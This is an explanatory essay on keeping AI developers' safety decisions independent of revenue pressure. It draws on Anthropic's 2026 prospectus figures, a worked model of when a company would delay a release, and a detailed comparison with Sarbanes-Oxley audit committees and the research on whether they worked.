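# Separating safety decisions from revenue decisions in AI companies

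## Why safety decisions and revenue conflict in AI companies

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models and earn money by selling access to them. They sometimes have reason to think that a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. A safety decision is a decision to restrict, delay, pause or permit a model's training, internal use or release based on the harm it could do. The company that makes this decision also loses revenue if it holds the model back. Separation means arrangements that stop revenue from controlling the people who make or check safety decisions, such as board committees with a veto, trusts that appoint directors, outside evaluators and legal duties.

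### The decisions and who makes them

A developer decides whether to continue training a model once early tests show a worrying ability. It also decides whether its own staff may use the model, which they often do well before any customer, and whether to release it, to whom, and with which functions blocked. Two slower decisions shape all of these: which test results should trigger extra safeguards (the thresholds), and how much money, staff and computing power to devote to those safeguards.

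Management makes most of these decisions, as in any technology company. Research leaders normally decide on training runs and internal use, and the chief executive decides on release with advice from an internal safety group. Management also drafts the thresholds in a written policy, the safety framework, which the board of directors may approve or review. Money for safeguards comes out of the same budget as everything else.

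Anthropic's own figures suggest that restricting even internal use of a model can have commercial consequences. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so keeping staff away from a new model could slow work across the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. He concluded that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

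### Shareholders, boards and public benefit corporations

Shareholders own the company. They normally elect the directors, have a claim on what is left after the company has paid everyone else, and lose only what they paid for their shares if the company fails. The directors form the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Management, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, runs the company day to day and supplies most of the information the board acts on.

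A board may hand part of its work to a committee of a few directors. The committee gets its powers from the board, the law or the stock exchange's rules, so some committees can only advise, while others can block decisions. The most familiar is the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor. Rules about committees often call for independent directors, who are not managers of the company and have no financial ties to it that the rules forbid.

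Directors of an American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but the law does not oblige them to take the most profitable course every time. Courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake in the outcome. A board that delays a model because it fears a disaster and the lawsuits that would follow is therefore fairly safe legally, though the law mostly does not require such caution.

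Some developers have changed their legal form to give caution more weight. One way is to place the business under a nonprofit parent, which has a stated mission and no shareholders, and which controls the business, usually by choosing its directors. OpenAI has this structure. Another is to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated version of its prospectus, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its specific purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

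The list of interests that directors must balance doesn't say how much weight to give each one. Directors can cite the public's interest to justify delaying a release or the stockholders' interest to justify shipping it, and claim to have balanced the interests either way. PBC status therefore widens what directors may consider without determining what they decide. Still, months before Anthropic's shares went on sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the status could cause some investors to discount the stock.

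### The commercial pressure in figures

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because in November 2026 it became the first standalone frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, as Financial Express reported from the amended filing. Over the same period an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic put this down mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity that it had secured through expensive short-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). (The net loss for the first nine months of the year, $104 billion, is a poor guide to the business: $94.3 billion of it is a non-cash charge that arose mostly because the company's own valuation went up.)

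Anthropic's spending commitments matter more for its safety decisions than its quarterly result does. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, and The Tribune reported that about $447.5 billion of this falls before December 2030. Spread evenly, that is roughly $9 billion a month, while third-quarter revenue ran at under $6 billion a month. The payments will not be even, but on any schedule the company needs revenue to keep growing fast or investors to keep supplying money. One set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, according to an Anthropic disclosure quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic would owe the same amount if a safety team wanted three more weeks.

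Safety tests also use scarce computing power. Anthropic told investors that customers want more of it than the company has, so any chip that runs these tests could have served a paying customer instead.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its Nasdaq listing and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took the total above $107 billion, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding. Its seven founders hold about 10%, which The Paypers valued at roughly $150 billion at the offer price. A one percent fall from that price would cost them about $1.5 billion on paper. New shareholders can do little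 by voting because a trust and the founders choose the directors, and a columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that the public would have no voice. Stock market pressure therefore has to reach Anthropic's managers through the value of their own and their employees' shares, and through the terms on which the company can raise money again.

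OpenAI is not publicly listed, and its revenue figures are less reliable. The Paypers, citing a Reuters report based on an unnamed source, wrote that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it projected $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. The same source said that growth had picked up after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. If so, the timing of a single release can greatly affect revenue. Similarly, Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when its models compared badly with those of its rivals.

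A short delay would risk each company's growth and its position among the leading AI companies, but would not ruin either one. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing.

### A delay that pays for society and not for the company

In a hypothetical example, a company has finished a model, and its safety staff ask for a delay to repair a weakness. The delay would cost the company $400 million and lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. Society's expected gain is one percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is well above the $400 million cost, so the delay is worthwhile.

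The company would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. It therefore counts only $200 million of the $1 billion, compares this with $400 million, and ships, without anyone in the company having lied or miscalculated.

The general rule is that a company guided by its own finances delays only if

(its share of the harm) × (reduction in probability) × (harm) > cost of delay.

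For society as a whole, the first term drops out. With these numbers, the company would choose on its own a delay that cost it less than $200 million, and a delay that cost more than $1 billion would not be worth it to anyone. The conflict is over delays that cost between those amounts. The company would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before it chose the $400 million delay. That cost is realistic, since a three-week delay that lost Anthropic a tenth of its sales, at its third-quarter rate, would cost about $390 million.

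The share of the harm that the company would actually pay for is hard to predict, because it depends on how courts would respond to a kind of accident that has not yet happened. That share is limited, however, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. A company worth $1.3 trillion could in principle pay for $100 billion of harm in full, but it could pay for at most 13% of $10 trillion of harm. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

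Even with the ceiling, shareholders have a strong interest in avoiding ruin. Reducing the chance of a $1.3 trillion loss by one percentage point is worth $13 billion to them, far more than the delay in the example costs. But reducing the chance of a $10 trillion harm by the same amount is worth $100 billion to society, and the gap grows with the size of the disaster.

Some of the damage from an accident at one AI company falls on its rivals, which adds to the harm that the company making the decision does not bear. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Rivals also weaken the case for waiting alone. Suppose that a competitor would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime,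 so that the delay lowers the probability of an accident by only 0.3 percentage points. The gain to society then falls to $300 million, less than the delay costs the company. This is a respectable reason to want all developers to slow down together, though a convenient one, because every developer can give it at once. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a statement that the company will not slow down by itself.

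### Whether safety pays for itself

Some people in the industry argue that there is little conflict because customers prefer safe models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safety work leads to commercial success. On this view, a reputation for safety brings in sales that reduce the cost of delay, and the conflict disappears if they reduce that cost to nothing.

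This argument has some merit. In the twelve months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year before, and the company advertised its caution throughout. But this does not show that caution caused the growth. Claude Code, a tool for writing software, drove much of the demand, and customers may choose it simply because it writes good software. Amodei is also not a neutral source on this question.

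Safety and revenue interests coincide when the customer would suffer the harm and can tell a safer model from a less safe one. A business does not want a model that deletes its files, leaks its data or ignores its instructions, and it will pay more for one that avoids these failures. The interests also coincide when an accident would be public and traceable to the company that caused it.

Safety and revenue conflict when the harm would fall on people other than the customer. A customer gains almost nothing from a safeguard that makes it harder for somebody else to design a pathogen, and may find it a nuisance if it also blocks legitimate work in biology. Safety and revenue also conflict when buyers can't see the benefit. Buyers can see that a rival's model came out first, but they can't see that a three-week delay reduced the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, so they won't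 pay for the delay. In the invented example, a reputation for safety would have to bring in more than $200 million from that one delay to change the company's decision. Investors seem aware of this conflict. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, and in the same answer told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases or limit its earnings from its most capable models.

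AI companies can lose customers by limiting how their models are used. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic kept its position and its revenue continued to rise, so a developer can sometimes refuse and still grow. The refusal still harmed its business, and the objection is that it should not have.

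### The six parts of separation

An arrangement that separates safety decisions from revenue has six parts, and a weakness in one can make the others ineffective. The example of the fictional company shows what each part does.

1. Authority to decide. Someone other than the person responsible for sales must be able to say no, and the model must stay unreleased until that person or body agrees. A committee that can only advise leaves the chief executive free to ship.

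2. Permitted considerations. The decider must be free to count harm to outsiders. A fully independent committee with instructions to protect shareholders alone would arrive at $200 million, exactly as management did, and approve the release.

3. Appointment and removal. If the chief executive or the investors can replace the members of the committee after an unwelcome answer, the veto lasts only as long as their patience.

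4. Pay and resources. A member whose wealth is mostly company stock shares in the $400 million loss. A member with no staff, budget or computing power has to rely on tests that management chose and ran.

5. Information and checking. Nobody can measure the one percentage point directly; somebody estimates it. If the team that wants to ship supplies an estimate of 0.2, the benefit to society shrinks to $200 million on paper, and even a committee that counts all of the harm will approve the release. Someone outside that team has to be able to test the model and question the figure.

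6. Enforcement. Management may ignore a refusal, or describe a release as a limited trial and go ahead. Someone must then have both the standing to object and a remedy that works, whether that is a court, a regulator, or directors who are willing to dismiss the chief executive.

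## How Sarbanes-Oxley separated audit oversight from management

American law already keeps judgments about a company's accounts away from the managers who would profit from them, using most of these six parts. Managers prepare a listed company's financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Investors want that outside opinion because managers' bonuses, shares and jobs depend on the figures.

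Until 2002, managers generally picked the auditor and negotiated its fee, even where the board formally approved the choice. Audit firms also sold consulting services to the companies they audited, so a firm that rejected a company's accounts could lose both its audit and consulting fees. "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client," Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002). He added that an auditor who always said yes could end up in jail.

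### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Antle was talking about Enron, an energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001, when it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms. The Los Angeles Times reported that Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting, in addition to other fees. Shortform's *Arthur Andersen*, a page on a book-summary website, puts Enron's total payments to the firm in 2000 at $52 million. If both figures cover the same year, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit, less than it earned from consulting.

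Some of the consulting concerned transactions that Andersen then had to audit. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on deals with LJM and Chewco. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran LJM, a group of investment funds that did business with Enron. Another Enron employee owned and ran Chewco.

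LJM also helped to set up four entities, the Raptors, which supposedly insured Enron against losses on its investments. Their main asset was a claim on Enron's own stock, so Enron was insuring itself, but the arrangement kept the losses out of its reported profits. Enron ended the arrangement in October 2001 and took a charge of about $710 million. Enron also cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, because Andersen had decided that a method it had used for the Raptors broke accounting rules. Investors sold, credit agencies downgraded the company, and it was bankrupt within two months.

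Enron already had a fairly expert audit committee. A former accounting professor chaired it, and another of its six members was a chartered accountant. In February 1999 Andersen gave the committee a one-page summary that marked all four listed accounting areas as high risk in some respect. The lead partner wrote in notes for the meeting that many of Enron's practices "push limits", and a colleague later confirmed through his lawyer that the partner had told the committee this. The chairman didn't recall hearing it. Nobody on the committee asked for a second opinion or a more cautious approach, and Andersen didn't recommend one.

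The directors said in their defence that management and Andersen had hidden the problems from them. Some of the evidence supports this. In February 2001 fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client and discussed Fastow's conflict of interest at length. Directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had no idea Andersen was worried. They also didn't know that Carl Bass, a senior Andersen partner, lost his Enron role the following month. In August an employee, Sherron Watkins, wrote to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, that she feared the company would "implode" in accounting scandals. In October the outside directors learned only that an anonymous employee had raised concerns, and they didn't see the letter until Enron had begun to collapse.

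The subcommittee nevertheless rejected the defence, because the board had approved the Raptors and the LJM arrangement and had heard about the risky accounting several times. It also found that a majority of the outside directors had financial ties to Enron, including three who sat on the audit committee. Lord Wakeham, the chartered accountant, received $72,000 for consulting in 2000 on top of his director's pay. John Mendelsohn was president of a cancer centre that had received nearly $600,000 from Enron and Lay over five years. Wendy Gramm worked at a university research centre that had also received Enron money. No audit committee member the subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

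Congress could address the ties, the consulting fees and the letter that went no further than the chief executive, but it is much harder to write a law that makes a director ask a follow-up question after hearing "push limits."

### What section 301 requires

The U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law that July. Section 301 requires stock exchanges to refuse to list the shares of any company whose audit committee doesn't meet certain standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, set out the details in Rule 10A-3, and its *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* put the rule into force in 2003. A company that doesn't correct a defect when given the chance can lose its listing, and with it easy access to most public investors.

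Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director. Apart from pay for board and committee work, members may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company. This rule excludes managers because they draw a salary. Members also may not be affiliates of the company, meaning people who control it, are controlled by it, or are controlled by the same person or entity.

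The current text, in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, blocks some obvious ways around the ban on fees. A payment to a member's spouse or young child counts as a payment to the member. So does a payment for legal, banking, accounting or consulting services to a firm where the member is a partner or executive. Lord Wakeham could not have kept both his consulting retainer and his seat under this rule. The rule probably would not have affected Mendelsohn or Gramm, because donations to a hospital or a university are not fees for such services.

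The audit committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, which reports to the committee. The committee also resolves disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. Finance chiefs therefore no longer decide whether to keep the firms that check their figures.

The other requirements give the committee the means to use this authority. It must have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Watkins could have used such a channel instead of writing to Lay. The committee may also hire its own lawyers and other advisers. It decides how much they and the auditor are paid, and the company must provide the money, so management can't agree to an investigation and then underfund it.

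Newly listed companies can phase in an independent audit committee. They need one independent member at listing, a majority after 90 days and only independent members after a year. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, could use this allowance until late 2027.

### The rules that support the committee

An independent audit committee would achieve little if the auditor still hoped to win consulting work from management. Section 201 therefore bans auditors from selling eight kinds of service to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and outsourced internal audit, which Andersen did for Enron. Auditors may sell other services, such as tax advice, but sections 201 and 202 require the audit committee to approve all but minor ones in advance. The company must disclose these approvals to investors.

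Long acquaintance can also make an auditor lenient. Under section 203, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave a client after five years in a row. The firm itself can stay as long as the committee wants, because Congress ordered only a study of requiring companies to change firms. Section 206 addresses auditors who hope for a job with the client. It bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. Enron had hired dozens of Andersen's accountants, according to Shortform, which gave those still at Andersen a reason to seem cooperative.

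Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers or others with a significant role in those controls.

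Under section 404, management must assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and publish the result. Controls are the routine procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment may not also make it. The auditor examines management's assessment and reports on it, although Congress later exempted smaller companies from the auditor's review.

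Section 407 is weaker. A company must disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why, but it doesn't have to appoint one. The rule would have changed nothing at Enron because its committee already had two members with accounting training and experience.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision, to check the auditors. The SEC appoints its five full-time members. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, and none may take money from an accounting firm apart from fixed retirement payments. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. It must inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 companies, and at least once every three years otherwise.

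The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies, set in proportion to their market value, so its budget doesn't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects. The Act also allowed the SEC to remove a board member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. Inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months.

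### One disputed sale, before and after 2002

Suppose a software company signs a contract in the last week of December. The customer pays $60 million in advance for three years of service, starting on 1 January. The company has delivered nothing yet, so it should report none of this money as revenue for the year now ending. The finance chief wants to report all of it, because otherwise the company will miss its annual target and its executives will lose their bonuses.

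If an accountant on the finance staff objected to an accounting decision before 2002, the finance chief could overrule her. Unless the company had another channel, she could complain only to people who worked for the finance chief or the chief executive. Now she can write anonymously to the audit committee, and section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley gives her some protection against retaliation if she is identified. The finance chief must also personally certify the accounts, which makes it harder to blame the staff later.

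The auditor's team then checks a sample of large December contracts and finds this one. The partner in charge says the revenue belongs to the next three years. Under the old system, the finance chief could mention that the firm's consulting contract was up for renewal, or start looking for another auditor. Neither threat works well when the committee approves the consulting and hires the auditor. Section 303 also makes it unlawful for an officer to fraudulently coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The finance chief might still quietly ask the firm for a more accommodating partner. The committee would have to notice the change and ask about it, which Enron's directors failed to do with Bass.

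Section 204 makes it difficult for a timid partner to settle the matter privately with the finance chief, because the auditor must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which one it prefers. The auditor must also give the committee important written exchanges with management, such as a list of errors the company has left uncorrected. The committee therefore hears about the $60 million even if management would rather it didn't. It can question both sides, pay for advice from another accountant, and decide between them.

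If the committee backs the auditor, the company defers the revenue. If it backs the finance chief, the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and section 401(a) requires the published accounts to include every material correction the auditor has identified under accounting rules, even if the committee disagrees. If the company publishes the false figure anyway and later has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, section 304 makes the chief executive and finance chief repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling company shares in the twelve months after the false report. PCAOB inspectors may also pick this audit for review and ask why the audit firm accepted the figure.

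The finance chief's best remaining option is to deceive everyone. If someone forges a record showing that the customer received the whole service in December, the accountant, the auditor and the committee may all approve the $60 million in good faith. Good controls make such a forgery harder, but the committee mostly sees only what others show it. The word "material" leaves another gap, because a $60 million error could transform a small company's results but pass as trivial at a company with $100 billion in revenue, as Enron claimed to have.

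### Where the separation stops

Section 301 restricts who may sit on the audit committee, but shareholders still elect the directors. Neither the Act nor Rule 10A-3 stops a controlling shareholder from replacing a troublesome independent director with a more agreeable one who also passes the independence test. Shareholders may also keep a vote on the choice of auditor, though the eCFR text requires any recommendation to them to come from the committee, not management.

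Committee members may also own the company's stock. Rule 10A-3 treats a non-executive director with up to 10% of the voting shares as not controlling the company, and a larger holding doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.3 trillion, a director with 1% of each class of shares would have $13 billion at stake and could still pass. This may do little harm to the accounts if the director plans to keep the shares and so wants accurate figures, but a director who hopes to sell soon may prefer flattering ones. The rule also exempts directors' ordinary pay, whatever its size or form. Enron's directors each received cash and stock worth about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies, and that pay would not have disqualified them.

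Companies still pay their own auditors. The audit committee now controls the payment, which weakens the conflict that Antle described, but an accounting firm that wants to keep a client still has to please someone there. The auditor's independence therefore depends largely on whether the committee's members prefer a strict auditor to a lenient one.

The committee's authority is also limited to the accounts and the audit. In the example, it can make the company report the $60 million in the right years, but it can't decide whether the company should have sold the software or whether the software is safe. If a product could bring ruinous lawsuits, the committee can ask whether the company has told investors about the risk, but management can respond by adding a paragraph to the annual report and continue selling the product.

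## Whether independent audit committees worked, and what carries over to AI safety

Companies' accounts became more reliable after 2002, but researchers have struggled to show that independent audit committees were the reason. This matters for AI because the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed voluntarily in September 2026, copies much of the committees' design.

### Independence and manipulated profits

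April Klein, an accounting professor at New York University, did one of the best-known studies from before the Act. She asked whether companies with independent audit committees did less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to distort reported profit. Nobody can observe this directly, so she estimated it from accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. For example, a company that counts a sale before the customer pays reports profit before it has the cash.

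Most accruals are innocent. A growing company sells more on credit, and a company with many factories deducts more for wear and tear. Klein therefore used other companies in the same industry to estimate a normal level:

accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment) + abnormal accruals

Klein divided each term by the company's total assets a year earlier to compare large companies with small ones. Abnormal accruals are the accruals that the other terms can't explain. She measured their size and ignored their direction, because managers sometimes have reasons to understate profit, for instance when they plan to buy the company themselves.

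*Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein 2000), an early version of her work, covers 687 observations of large American companies in the early 1990s. Abnormal accruals were about a third smaller where independent directors held a majority on the audit committee, after she adjusted for company size, debt and recent results. The median company had abnormal accruals equal to 4% of its assets, so a difference of a third would be a little over 1% of assets. However, companies with fully independent committees did not differ significantly from the rest.

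The majority result may be fragile. In comparisons without those allowances, it disappeared when Klein moved the cut-off from half to 40% or 60%. She took this to mean that half is the critical threshold, which is plausible if a majority can outvote management's allies. But a real effect would normally still appear after a small change in the definition. The final article, *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002), reports a more general link between independence and smaller abnormal accruals. It also reports that abnormal accruals rose sharply when companies made their boards or committees less independent.

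### The case against the mandate

Congress required every member of a company's audit committee to be independent. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that it had ignored the research. She collected sixteen studies of committee independence. Ten found no improvement from full independence, whether they measured company performance or signs of bad accounting such as fraud and restatements (corrections to published accounts). One gave inconsistent results. Five were favourable, but Romano judged three of them unreliable because their methods were flawed. She proposed that Congress make the requirement optional.

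Romano's count is good evidence against requiring every member of an audit committee to be independent. It is weaker evidence about independence in general, because many of the companies in these studies already had mostly independent committees, and she called the evidence on independent majorities mixed. Fraud is also rare, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. Romano reasonably replied to this last point that journals usually prefer to publish positive findings, yet here they had published a series of negative ones.

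She also noted that some studies linked accurate accounts more closely to financial expertise on the committee than to complete independence. The Act requires complete independence but not financial expertise.

*Criticizing the Critics* (Brown, 2006) defended the Act. Brown argued that scholars attacked it so fiercely because it rejected their belief that competition alone improves corporate law. He thought the Act appeared to have improved how companies were run, but accepted that nobody yet had definitive data on whether some of its provisions were worth their cost.

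A later study, Kim and Klein's *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?* (2017), had a better way to test the requirement. It examined a similar rule that the stock exchanges had already adopted in December 1999, which called for at least three committee members, all independent. This rule concerned only audit committees and came well before the Enron scandal, so fewer other changes could confuse the results. Of the 1,122 companies studied, 40.8% already met the standard in 1998.

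If investors had expected the rule to help, shares in companies that had to change their audit committees should have done better than shares in companies that did not on the eight occasions when news about the rule came out. Kim and Klein found no significant difference, even for companies with a record of poor accounting. They then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' accounts changed. For example, if abnormal accruals fell from 5% to 4% of assets at companies that had to change their committees, and from 4% to 3% at the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be zero, because both groups improved by one percentage point. Kim and Klein found no evidence that the rule had reduced restatements, fraud or earnings management.

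This is the most direct evidence on the requirement, and it is unfavourable. But only about 1.2% of the companies, or roughly 13, had announced a restatement between 1996 and 1998, so the share-price test had very little data on the serious failures that audit committees exist to prevent. Also, only 67.3% of the companies met the standard by 2002. Kim and Klein checked whether weak enforcement explained the result by repeating the share-price test with the dates on which Sarbanes-Oxley moved through Congress, and again found no sign that investors expected a benefit.

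### Why the causes are hard to isolate

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), for instance, found that earnings management through accruals rose steadily from 1987 to 2002 and then fell. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that the share of exposed corporate frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%. Most studies also linked greater committee independence with better reporting, but Coates and Srinivasan found no direct evidence that the independence requirement had contributed to the improvement.

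The main difficulty is that so much changed at once. The Act covered audit committees, consulting by auditors, executive certification of accounts, internal controls and the inspection of auditors. Around the same time, the exchanges tightened their rules for whole boards, the SEC received more money, and investors had just watched Enron and Andersen collapse. Any of these could have made finance chiefs more careful. The Act also applied to all large listed companies, so researchers had no similar group of exempt American companies for comparison.

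Studies from before the Act can compare companies with more and less independent audit committees, but companies at that time largely chose how independent their committees were. *Economic determinants of audit committee independence* (Klein, 2002) found that committees were less independent at companies with strong growth opportunities and at companies with repeated losses. A fast-growing company that loses money may have unusual accruals whoever sits on its committee, so a simple comparison could wrongly blame the committee. It could also wrongly credit an independent committee for honest accounts, because managers who are already honest may welcome strict oversight.

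The best causal evidence concerns other parts of the Act. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million were exempt from section 404's checks on financial controls. Iliev (2010), whose work Coates and Srinivasan review, compared companies just above that line with those just below it, which should be very similar, and found that those above reported their profits more cautiously. Small companies' shares also rose when the SEC postponed the checks for them. The checks therefore seem to have improved the accounts, but to have cost more than investors in small companies thought they were worth.

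Inspecting auditors also seems to have worked. According to DeFond and Lennox (2011), 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act. The firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed, and their former clients received better audits afterwards. DeFond and Lennox attribute the departures to PCAOB inspections.

The evidence for banning most consulting by auditors is much weaker, although Andersen's consulting fees from Enron made the danger seem obvious. Consulting fees fell from about 51% of what audit clients paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21% in 2005, but Coates and Srinivasan found little evidence in the accounting literature that these fees had harmed financial reporting.

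After 2002, managers manipulated accruals less but relied more on real business decisions to reach their profit targets, such as cutting discretionary spending or producing more goods than usual to lower the reported cost of each one. An auditor can approve these accounts because the figures are accurate.

### Independent on paper and in practice

A director can have no financial tie to a company and still owe her seat to its chief executive. In Klein's early sample, 52% of companies either had the chief executive on the committee that nominated directors or had no such committee. Carcello, Neal, Palmrose and Scholz (2011), in *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, found that independent and expert audit committees were associated with fewer restatements only where the chief executive had not helped choose the directors.

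Friendship is even harder to detect with a rule. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The Audit Committee*, distinguished social ties based on friendship from those used mainly for professional advice. Companies whose committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive bought less auditing and managed their earnings more. Advice ties did not seem to do harm. A ban on every connection would therefore remove some useful directors, while the usual ban on fees still lets the chief executive's friends serve.

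For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal (2009) interviewed 42 serving audit committee members. Many described real efforts to monitor the accounts and said they avoided committees that existed only for show, but the interviews also revealed practices that looked ceremonial. Such practices may be more common than the interviews suggest, because people have reason to exaggerate their own diligence.

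Strict independence rules can also deprive a committee of expertise. About 2% of the companies that Kim and Klein studied, including Apple and Costco, used an exemption in the 1999 rule to keep a member who was not independent, and cited the member's experience and expertise as the reason. The problem would be worse at AI companies, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. A rule copied from section 301 would exclude many of these people but still admit a friend of the chief executive who has no background in AI.

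### The case for copying the audit model

Supporters of an audit system for AI safety can point out that American accounting lacked several of its present strengths until recently. Before 2002, auditors answered to state licensing authorities and to self-regulation with little enforcement. Audit firms dominated their part-time oversight board, which had little authority. Twelve years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had more than 600 staff and an annual budget of $180 million. That AI has no such body is a reason to build one, and the research suggests that inspectors and tested controls are the parts most worth copying.

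Someone can also check the work even if the two sides in a company disagree about how dangerous AI is. In the earlier example of the $400 million delay, the launch team could win approval by understating how much the delay would reduce the risk. An outside examiner might not know the true figure, but she could still find out whether the team had run the tests it described, left out bad results, or changed the pass mark after seeing the scores.

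Whether this is enough depends on how AI safety differs from accounting.

### Standards, examiners and penalties

Auditors work from accepted standards. In the example of the $60 million contract, accountants can look up when the company may report the revenue. AI developers have no comparable agreement on which test results make a model too dangerous to release. The analogy is still useful, because an examiner can begin by checking a developer against its own safety framework. But the developer can rewrite that framework, so somebody independent would eventually have to set a minimum standard and keep revising it.

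Accounting shows that revising standards can work, and how companies push for it. After companies complained loudly about the cost of auditing financial controls, the PCAOB replaced its 2004 standard with a looser one in 2007. In a later SEC survey, most respondents said the changes had reduced their costs by 25% or more a year. A body that sets AI standards could drop useless tests in the same way, but companies would also complain about the cost of useful ones.

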